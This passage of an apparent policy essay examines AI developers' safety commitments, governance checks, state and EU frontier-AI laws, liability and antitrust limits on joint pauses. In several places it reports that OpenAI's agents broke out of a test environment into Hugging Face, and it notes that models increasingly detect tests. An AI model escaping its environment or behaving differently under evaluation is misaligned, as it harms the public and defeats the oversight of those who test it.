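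| A competitor has a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

In the first case, Anthropic will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Such a model may be close. METR estimated in 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is a similar speed-up, though the estimate uses a different baseline and covers only well-specified tasks.

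The table has no row for a close race against a careless rival, the situation the exclusion argument concerns. The median leader on Epoch AI's index has stayed on top for about seven weeks, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that no rival is close. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but every company has that freedom without a policy.

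In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals. It grades its own progress on these goals and does not treat them as binding. By April it had met two. One was to launch some research projects, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development was that the world might become less safe if only one company paused, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful firms would lose the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

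In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons:

- **Unclear tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they ended.
- **Politics.** The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
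- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it preferred to change the policy openly rather than define the higher levels so loosely that it would easily meet them.

By Anthropic's account, competition had not yet forced it to act. It had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, and it wrote that a situation in which pausing alone would be harmful "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected to face that situation. Competition can therefore weaken a firm's commitments before it takes any of the firm's customers.

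The main reason depends on rivals ignoring a pause. In Gan's calculation, when one of three labs slows down, the other two slow somewhat too. Gan leaves out the safety research that a paused lab might stop doing, which is the loss that worries Anthropic. But the company could also have kept its promise and asked for an exception if the bad case arose. The insider replies that the promise was never as firm as it looked, and that Anthropic is responsible for the false impression. If so, the rewrite gave up less than its critics say, because the 2023 promise was already weaker than its readers thought.

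### Did Anthropic become less careful?

We can compare Anthropic over time on the four tests of a safety-oriented firm. Its commitments are weaker than in 2023. Its delays don't look shorter, since it held back its first chatbot for some months in 2022, and in 2026 it kept Mythos from the public for four months and postponed pretraining. It lost the Pentagon as a customer over its usage limits around the time it weakened its commitments. It reported that 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026, but there is no early figure to compare this with.

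So Anthropic has weakened its promise but, as far as outsiders can see, has not become less cautious. But in 2026 it overtook OpenAI in sales and had more demand than it could serve, and a firm gives up the least by being cautious in such a year. A binding promise would matter most when the firm was behind and its managers wanted to skip a precaution, and Anthropic's promise now largely excludes that case.

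### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's rivals had already written similar exceptions into their policies. In February 2025 Google DeepMind added a warning to its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and its safeguards would have to remain stricter than the other developer's.

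Safety practices also seem to have slipped that spring. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its time for safety testing from months to days, and Google DeepMind released its flagship model weeks before its safety report, which was thin, according to Obsolete. OpenAI became more cautious in 2026, when it paused training and shelved a model, but this was after its own agents had broken into another company.

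Each of these exceptions sounds reasonable, but together they allow the least careful developer to lower the standard for the rest. If one firm with no comparable policy releases a dangerous model, the other three can all relax without breaking a promise. The exceptions don't require them to relax, and OpenAI's conditions would require it to do so publicly, which may discourage it.

### The race to the top

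Anthropic has long argued that a leading developer can raise its rivals' standards by showing that a precaution works and that customers and staff like it, because other developers then copy it to avoid looking worse. This "race to the top" is also a reason to stay at the frontier, since few firms would copy a company that had fallen behind.

Anthropic counts the spread of safety frameworks as a success. It notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, that other companies now use classifiers against biological weapons, and that California, New York and the EU have begun to require developers to have such frameworks. But the dates of the first frameworks also fit another explanation.

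| Developer | First framework | Months after Anthropic's | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | The UK had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its November summit |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | A summit in Seoul was days away |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 | The deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul had arrived |

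The developers published their policies in roughly the order expected from a race to the top, with Anthropic's closest rivals first. But they published around government deadlines, and Meta's long wait is hard to attribute to Anthropic's example. Some of the spread may also have happened without Anthropic's influence, because ARC Evals, the nonprofit that became METR, was promoting the approach to the whole industry. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with ideas behind its own 2023 policy.

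The explanations are compatible, because governments found it easier to ask for what one company had already done. Anthropic probably brought the frameworks forward by some months and gave lawmakers a model. There is much less evidence that it made the frameworks stricter, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both added exceptions that apply when rivals are careless, and Anthropic then widened its own.

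In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. If OpenAI keeps that pledge, it will be stronger evidence than the frameworks, because no government asked for this precaution.

The Pentagon dispute is evidence against the claim. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and within hours of the government's response OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics said its agreement left room for surveillance of US citizens. A rival may copy a precaution that attracts staff, but it has a strong reason not to copy one that has just left a large customer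 looking for another supplier.

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute and has long campaigned for AI regulation, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic is just the most striking case, because it talked the most about safety. He blames the companies for the race, which he says might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

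Anthropic can reply that it has supported laws requiring transparency. It also writes in its policy that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant developers. The two sides are therefore fairly close on the remedy, but they disagree about how much a company should do before the law requires it. Even a successful race to the top includes only the firms that choose to join, and a firm that doesn't could cause a catastrophe.

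### Who could hold Anthropic to its word?

Anthropic's managers can rewrite their own policy, so a promise binds them only if somebody else can stop them. The company's main check of this kind is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is meant to have five independent trustees, and its single share lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it could replace the directors who can.

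The founders are the other centre of power. Their company, Founder LLC, has 50.1% of the votes on general matters and gives each of the seven founders one vote, according to Financial Express. Four founders who agree can therefore outvote all public shareholders combined on those matters.

Suppose managers want to release a dangerous model because a rival is about to release a similar one. Under version 3.0, if that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report justifying the release. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to ask for an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers.

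The trust has two weaknesses in such a conflict. The board need only consult the trust before changing the policy, although the trust could respond by changing the board. And on thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The trust has been slow to use its powers. TIME reported that it would appoint three of five directors by November 2024, but Obsolete found that Anthropic's website listed only four directors in May 2025.

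In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. The dispute was not purely about safety, but it shows that a board's formal power may count for little when employees would follow the chief executive to a rival.

The founders also have a financial reason to avoid delays. Dario Amodei's 245 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, which would leave him with about $4 billion. If a delay cut the share price by a tenth, he would lose about $400 million and the charities about $1.6 billion.

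Public benefit status allows managers to be careful but doesn't require it. Because Anthropic's board has to balance profit against other interests, shareholders would struggle to win a lawsuit over a cautious delay. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so a member of the public who thinks Anthropic is being reckless cannot. OpenAI's business also became a public benefit corporation in 2025, so the status doesn't distinguish a cautious firm from its rivals.

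Embedded evaluators can find broken promises, which has to happen before anyone can act on them, but Anthropic can redact what its evaluators publish. The company's policy also provides for formal outside reviews of its risk reports, but requires them only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly, so the company could release a model before they finish. Anthropic says it will try to move the review ahead of the board's decision.

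### Slowing down alone

In its prospectus, Anthropic accepts evaluators but treats the rest of what Amodei calls pacing the frontier as something the whole industry must do together, according to thezvi. It had similarly said in a June report that it would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

Amodei sounded much firmer on the day the shares began trading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his promise to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", without bending to business or political pressure. He did not mention any condition about rivals. Eleven days later he announced the six-week pretraining delay, which Anthropic began without waiting for anyone else.

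Anthropic will apparently accept a short delay on its own but won't promise a long one. That fits its finances, since it can afford several months of caution but not several years. Without such a promise, outsiders have to rely on Amodei's judgement of how long a delay is necessary, which he would make while rivals were catching up.

### Staying out of the market

A developer could avoid some of this pressure by selling nothing. The main example is Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever founded in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who dismissed Altman. The founders planned to build a safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without releasing any products first, so that short-term commercial pressure wouldn't affect their work.

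SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion by April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. So investors will fund a company with no sales, at least when a researcher as famous as Ilya Sutskever runs it. But $3 billion would cover only about three months of Anthropic's spending on computing for research, training and internal use in early 2026. Sutskever argued in November 2025 that the gap is smaller than it looks, because large developers use much of their computing power to serve customers. Anthropic's accounts suggest otherwise, since at least two-thirds of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving customers.

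SSI has no customers, but it can still lose people. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company in 2025, and Gross, then SSI's chief executive, left to join Meta that summer. Something similar happened on a larger scale at Inflection and Adept.

Staying out of the market removes the risk of losing customers through a late release, but firms without customers can still race to build the first superintelligence. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams sell nothing and still cut corners on safety because each wants to finish first. SSI's secrecy could make the race worse, since rivals who can't see its progress have less reason to trust its restraint. SSI also gives up most of its influence on industry practice, because it has no product whose precautions other firms could copy.

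Sutskever had become less sure of the plan by November 2025, when SSI had still not released a product. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more weight on releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it does and prepare for it. He also said SSI might change course if superintelligence took much longer than expected. In that case, SSI would enter the market years after its rivals, with no customers or experience serving them.

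## Does safety regulation protect careful firms or entrench the largest?

A law can require a developer and its rivals to take a precaution that the developer's managers might otherwise drop under pressure. The developer then doesn't lose customers by being careful. But every firm also has to pay to show that it complies. If that cost is about the same for all of them, it is hardest for the smallest firms to afford, so a rule written to protect careful developers could reduce their number.

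### One rule, two effects

In the earlier example, customers could avoid the cost of a misuse filter by moving to a developer without one. They can't do that if the law requires every developer to run the filter. Compulsory delays work the same way, and in Gan's calculations a common rule reduced the danger far more than one lab could alone.

Safety regulation protects careful firms only if it covers every supplier their customers could switch to and requires the precautions themselves. A law that only requires firms to describe their precautions leaves careful firms with higher costs than their rivals.

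A $10 million audit costs a developer with $50 million in sales 20% of its revenue, compared with 2% for a developer with $500 million and 0.02% for one with $50 billion. If the smallest developer would otherwise have made a 10% profit, the audit turns its $5 million profit into a $5 million loss.

Real audits cost more at bigger companies, which have more staff and models to examine. If an audit costs $1 million plus 0.1% of revenue, the three firms pay 2.1%, 0.3% and 0.1% of their revenue, so the smallest still pays about 20 times the share that the largest does.

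Mandatory delays can hurt a small firm more than fees do. A start-up with $60 million in the bank that spends $10 million a month would spend half its cash during a three-month test. Anthropic, with roughly $250 billion, could wait out the same three months.

### Evidence from other industries

The best-known evidence that regulation favours large firms comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for EU visitors, for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began, the websites used 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the top vendors than the small ones, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained most.

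The cost of audits probably isn't the main explanation, because few vendors would go out of business in a week. The websites could themselves face legal trouble if a vendor mishandled data, so they may have seen well-known vendors as safer. AI buyers could reason the same way. A hospital that is liable for its supplier's mistakes might prefer Google to a start-up, even if the law exempts the start-up from every duty.

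By the end of 2018 both changes had faded overall, though they persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. Small vendors may have learned to comply, or websites may have noticed that enforcement was mild. In the second case, the concentration might have lasted under a stricter regulator.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They estimate that GDPR also halved the entry of new apps and drove out about a third of the available ones.

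Medicines fit the same pattern. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, found that US drug-approval rules severely reduced the research productivity of small companies. Large companies also lost some productivity, but they made up for it with higher sales because they faced less competition.

Safety rules can also help good suppliers. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Its cities made the cards compulsory on different dates, so researchers could compare them. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that revenue rose about 6% at restaurants with an A, rose less than 1% at those with a B, and fell about 1% at those with a C. The inspections already existed, so the cards added almost no cost.

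Jin and Leslie also reported that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) dispute this in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before grading began, and neighbouring counties without new grades saw the same fall in admissions. The finding on revenue matters more here because it shows that customers will reward a careful seller once they can recognise one, at least when the danger is to themselves.

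Aviation company leaders urged Congress to pass the Air Commerce Act of 1926 for a similar reason. They thought passengers would not trust flying without federal standards, and the act introduced pilot licences and aircraft safety certificates. US airlines carried about 6,000 passengers that year and around 400,000 in 1930. Government mail contracts, better aircraft and Charles Lindbergh's 1927 transatlantic flight all contributed to the growth, so it is unclear how much of it the rules caused.

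These cases suggest that the effect of regulation depends heavily on the type of rule. Rules that make quality visible can be cheap and help good suppliers, while costly approval before sale tends to reduce the number of small suppliers.

### What the current AI rules require

Three US states have passed laws on frontier models, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as sharing one core template. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares them with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and the accord that six companies signed at the White House. The state entries draw on the text of the New York and Illinois laws and on the comparison in KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

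| Rule | Whom it covers | Main requirements | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days; penalties up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement with the state; penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
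| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Takes effect in January 2027; framework and audit duties start in January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of any size; extra duties for models presumed to pose "systemic risk", above 10^25 calculations | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; for systemic risk, also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |
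| White House accord | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA | Internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 |

The state laws do less to hold firms to a common safety standard than they appear to. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to comply with its own framework, but the law doesn't fix how strict that framework must be. A firm breaks the law if it promises six weeks of testing and does only five, but not if it promises none. A promise to pause like the one Anthropic made in 2023 would now be a legal risk for the company making it, which gives careful firms a reason to write vague frameworks.

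The same laws should also help careful firms by making them easier to recognise. They forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and require large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their frameworks. Illinois adds an auditor who may see unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the developer. Hygiene grades did the same for careful restaurants, though AI buyers would be reading a redacted report instead of a posted letter grade.

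A $3 million fine would not deter a firm that wanted to avoid delaying a model. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, and launching a model six weeks late might cost it about $1 billion, on the earlier estimate. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue might deter such a firm, since it would be $1.5 billion for a developer with $50 billion in revenue.

California nearly had a tougher law, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it included yearly outside audits, 72-hour reporting and penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, the penalties could have reached $100 million and $300 million.

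Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the first big incident of its kind, the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Pho also reports that Scott Wiener, the senator behind both bills, calls the narrower law a mistake. The definitions in New York and Illinois suggest why the incident wasn't covered, since they count a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and catastrophic harm only above 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

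The accord addresses models that break into other systems, but it has no legal force. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the signatories will meet regularly to set standards, and that the accord's measures could later become law. The accord names no government auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each signatory can therefore hire a different auditor to apply a different test.

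### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation, partly because it keeps out new competitors. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting this in AI. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said large companies were spreading fear of human extinction to burden open-source competitors. Two years later David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said hurt start-ups.

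The charge that safety regulation entrenches the largest firms has some merit. Sam Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models, and a licence is the kind of barrier that Stigler described. Anthropic was already publishing a safety framework when it endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, so the law required its rivals to do what it was doing voluntarily. OpenAI opposed the bill but asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company under pressure over an accident may want stricter rules because it thinks they are needed, or because they would impose costs on its rivals too.

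People also move between the companies and the bodies that advise on the rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, discloses that one member of its writing group now works at Anthropic and one adviser at OpenAI. A third contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports. Few people understand frontier models well enough to regulate them, so some movement is unavoidable, and it doesn't show that anyone skewed the advice.

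The main reply to the charge of entrenchment is that the laws exempt small firms. Dario Amodei made this point when replying to Sacks in October 2025, and said that Anthropic had supported the $500 million exemption and sells to thousands of start-ups. A company that wanted to shut out newcomers would have lobbied for a lower threshold.

Much of the lobbying has also opposed state regulation. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that California's legislators weakened SB 53 after pressure from the technology industry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants Congress to replace state laws with one national standard. Its president, Matt Schruers, argues that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.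 His argument has merit for broad state laws, but the three frontier laws do not cover most small businesses.

The charge of regulatory capture therefore fits a licensing scheme much better than it fits the laws that passed, though a weaker version still applies to them. According to the RAISE Act's findings, major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so legislators largely wrote the leaders' existing practice into law. This hardly blocks start-ups, but the leaders have to change little and can say that the government has approved their methods.

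### Where to draw the line

Computing power is a convenient threshold because a developer knows before training whether it will cross it, but it is a poor measure of danger. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047 argued that a fixed threshold would eventually cover routine models while missing smaller, more efficient ones with worrying abilities. Distillation makes the second problem worse because it needs far less computing. KPMG expects the number of covered companies to grow quickly by 2030 unless legislators update the thresholds.

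A revenue threshold exempts small firms but is an even worse measure of danger. The state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, and Anthropic's was $386 million in 2024. If the laws had applied in 2025, Anthropic would have been exempt from the framework duty in the year it released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards against biological weapons. Safe Superintelligence, which sells nothing, would be exempt however powerful its models became. It would still have to report serious incidents if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but New York's main penalties apply only to large developers.

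New York's legislature originally passed a different test, which covered developers spending more than $100 million a year on computing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. That test would suit this problem better, because a secretive, well-funded developer spends heavily long before it earns anything. It would still exempt most start-ups.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes a worry that firms will stay just under the thresholds or restructure to avoid them. The state laws count affiliates' revenue, so a firm can't get under the revenue threshold simply by splitting its revenue among affiliates. The incentive to stay under it also looks weak for a growing company, since a $10 million audit would take about a week's revenue for a firm earning $500 million a year. A firm with flat sales and thin profits has more reason to stop at $499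 million.

A capability threshold would cover any model able to do something dangerous, such as guiding an attack on a power grid. That is the right target, but somebody has to test every plausible model to find out which ones it covers. If developers pay for the tests, small firms bear the cost that the exemption was supposed to spare them. The tests have also become less reliable as models get better at detecting them.

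### Sharing the cost of testing

Public testing can let regulation protect careful firms without entrenching the largest. Suppose a good set of tests for dangerous abilities costs $50 million to build and $1 million to run on one model. Ten developers that each built their own tests and ran them on one model would spend $510 million in total. A public institute that built the tests once and ran them on all ten models would spend $60 million. If it charged developers in proportion to revenue, and the other nine together had $100 billion in revenue, a developer with $50 million would pay about $30,000.

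New York already plans to recover its running costs from large developers in pro rata shares, which is a small step in this direction. Illinois instead makes each developer hire its own auditor. The law forbids tying the auditor's pay to its findings, but the developer decides whether to hire it again, so an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. A public tester does not depend on the developer for business, though it may struggle to pay enough to hire the people it needs.

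Shared tests would also make results comparable, which buyers need to reward careful firms. Companies could build such tests together without government involvement, within the limits antitrust law sets on cooperation between rivals.

### Making developers pay for harm

Under liability rules, a developer pays when its model does damage, and a firm that causes none faces little added fixed cost. Liability should therefore favour careful firms without favouring large ones. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the company created a public nuisance by using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state filed under general laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices, so it could act where SB 53 did not allow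 it to. No court has ruled on the claims.

In the working paper *Regulating the Innovators*, Parker Rogers studied types of medical devices for which US regulators had relaxed approval requirements. New devices and new firms became more common, especially small and inexperienced firms, while injuries did not measurably rise and in some cases fell. Rogers suggests that manufacturers took more care because lighter approval exposed them to more lawsuits. That incentive may be weaker for AI firms, because a victim of a biological attack might never learn which model helped the attacker, whereas an injured patient can usually identify the device.

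Liability restrains small developers least because they have the least to lose. Compulsory insurance, with premiums that rise with risk, would narrow that gap for accidents small enough to insure.

A safe harbour, which protects a firm from lawsuits if it meets set conditions, can undo the advantage. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced that February, would free developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A careless firm can publish these documents as easily as a careful one. By contrast, New York's RAISE Act gives victims no new right to sue but leaves their rights under other laws intact.

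### Developers outside the rule

A precaution required by law becomes a competitive disadvantage again if customers can buy from a firm the law doesn't cover. This is less of a problem within the United States. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, since different practices for each state would be awkward to maintain.

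Congress may change that. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that covers developers above 10^26 calculations, originally would have barred states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed on 19 November 2026 to let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A federal minimum would help careful firms more than a federal ceiling would, because it would raise the least careful developer's standards without lowering those of the rest.

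Safety laws are harder to enforce against foreign developers. New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating in the state, wherever its maker is based. Making a model available for others to copy counts as deploying it, so a Chinese company that publishes a frontier model's weights could owe New York a report. If the company has no office or assets in the state, New York would struggle to collect a penalty.

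Open weights weaken regulation even when the developer cooperates and publishes a safety framework, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards and run it without the developer knowing. The best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in early 2026, so a rule that binds only closed models protects the public from a given ability for roughly that long. The EU exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

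Rules for open models can also burden the wrong firm. Illinois counts computing from both the original training run and later modifications. On a literal reading, a start-up that adapts another firm's frontier model becomes a frontier developer, although its duties stay light if its revenue is below $500 million. The European Commission's guidelines avoid most of this problem by treating a firm that modifies a model as a provider only if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

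Governments could instead regulate the companies that host open models for customers. Hosts have offices and assets in the country, and they could refuse to serve a model that had failed a public test. That would stop a careless foreign supplier from taking a careful firm's ordinary business customers. It would not stop people from running the model on their own hardware, and some of the people whom misuse filters are meant to block would do that.

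## Can rivals lawfully agree to slow down together?

A law that binds every developer can take years to pass. In the meantime, developers could agree to take the same precautions, so that none loses customers by being the only one to wait. The obstacle is competition law (antitrust law in the United States), whose main purpose is to stop rivals from agreeing to offer customers less.

### What the law forbids

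Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would forbid most business contracts, so US courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as unlawful per se, which means they won't hear any justification for them. Price-fixing is the best-known kind, and agreements between competitors to limit output are another. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

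Safety has been a poor defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and a court could not decide that one industry was too dangerous for competition. Felstead thinks a court would probably reject the same argument from AI developers. But he thinks it might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that starts only when a model fails a test, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't customers.

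The more promising defence is the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows rivals to restrict competition between themselves if the restriction is secondary to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary to it. For example, two companies developing a drug together may each promise not to work on a competing drug until they finish.

In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU bans agreements that restrict competition, and also "concerted practices", in which firms coordinate without a formal agreement. Exchanging sensitive information can be enough, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). The article's third paragraph exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

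- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- It contains no restriction that the benefit doesn't require.
- It leaves substantial competition in the market.

Firms judge for themselves whether they qualify and have to prove it if a regulator or court challenges them. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors allow firms to count benefits to society as a whole if the product's buyers largely overlap with the people who benefit. Chatbot users should meet that condition more easily than most groups of buyers, since there are more than a billion of them and a catastrophe would hurt them along with everyone else. In theory, a safety agreement has a better chance of being considered in Europe than in the United States.

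### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

An agreement becomes legally riskier as it leaves fewer competitive decisions to each firm. The risk ratings below are inferences from older cases because courts have not yet decided a case about AI safety.

| What rivals agree on | What each firm still decides alone | Legal risk in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing technical threat data | Everything about its products | Very low |
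| Common test protocols | What to do about the results | Low, if the tests are open to all and firms don't see each other's plans |
| Conditions for release | What to build, and when to seek approval | Substantial |
| A joint limit on training or release dates | Prices and features | High, and possibly unlawful per se |

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, said that firms could usually share information about cyberattacks without breaking that law. Their statement covered technical details, such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, but not prices, output, costs or plans. In 2015 Congress exempted the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law. An article on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, treats reports of model vulnerabilities, malicious uses and incidents as the AI equivalent.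 A developer whose agents had broken out of a test environment could probably tell its rivals how the agents escaped.

Rivals can share the cost of building tests for dangerous abilities. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge joint research by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, not the triple damages usual in antitrust cases. The law firm Holland & Knight calls this partial protection, since the act does not cover everything a slowdown would involve.

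Companies can also use a shared standard to shut out competitors. In the 1980s US makers of steel electrical conduit recruited about 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against letting builders use plastic conduit. They argued that plastic was a fire hazard, and they won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the manufacturers could be liable under antitrust law. AI developers who write a test could likewise favour their own methods over a newcomer's, so it would be safer for an independent body with open membership to write it.

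A shared evaluator can create antitrust risk too. In July 2026 a US appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casino-hotels had fixed room rates through shared software that drew on each hotel's private data, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). An evaluator working inside several AI companies would also hold competitors' private data. If it told one company what another's unreleased model could do, plaintiffs could make a similar claim. Evaluators would need to report on each company to the public or a regulator without passing secrets to rivals.

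**Conditions for release.** Holland & Knight describe an agreement in which a model that shows a given dangerous ability, such as exploiting software flaws at a certain success rate, must pass agreed safety checks before further development or release. Felstead discusses a similar scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until the developer has investigated and fixed the problem. In one version, each developer signs a separate contract with a common auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend than a direct agreement between developers, but one firm's failed test would still delay another firm's product.

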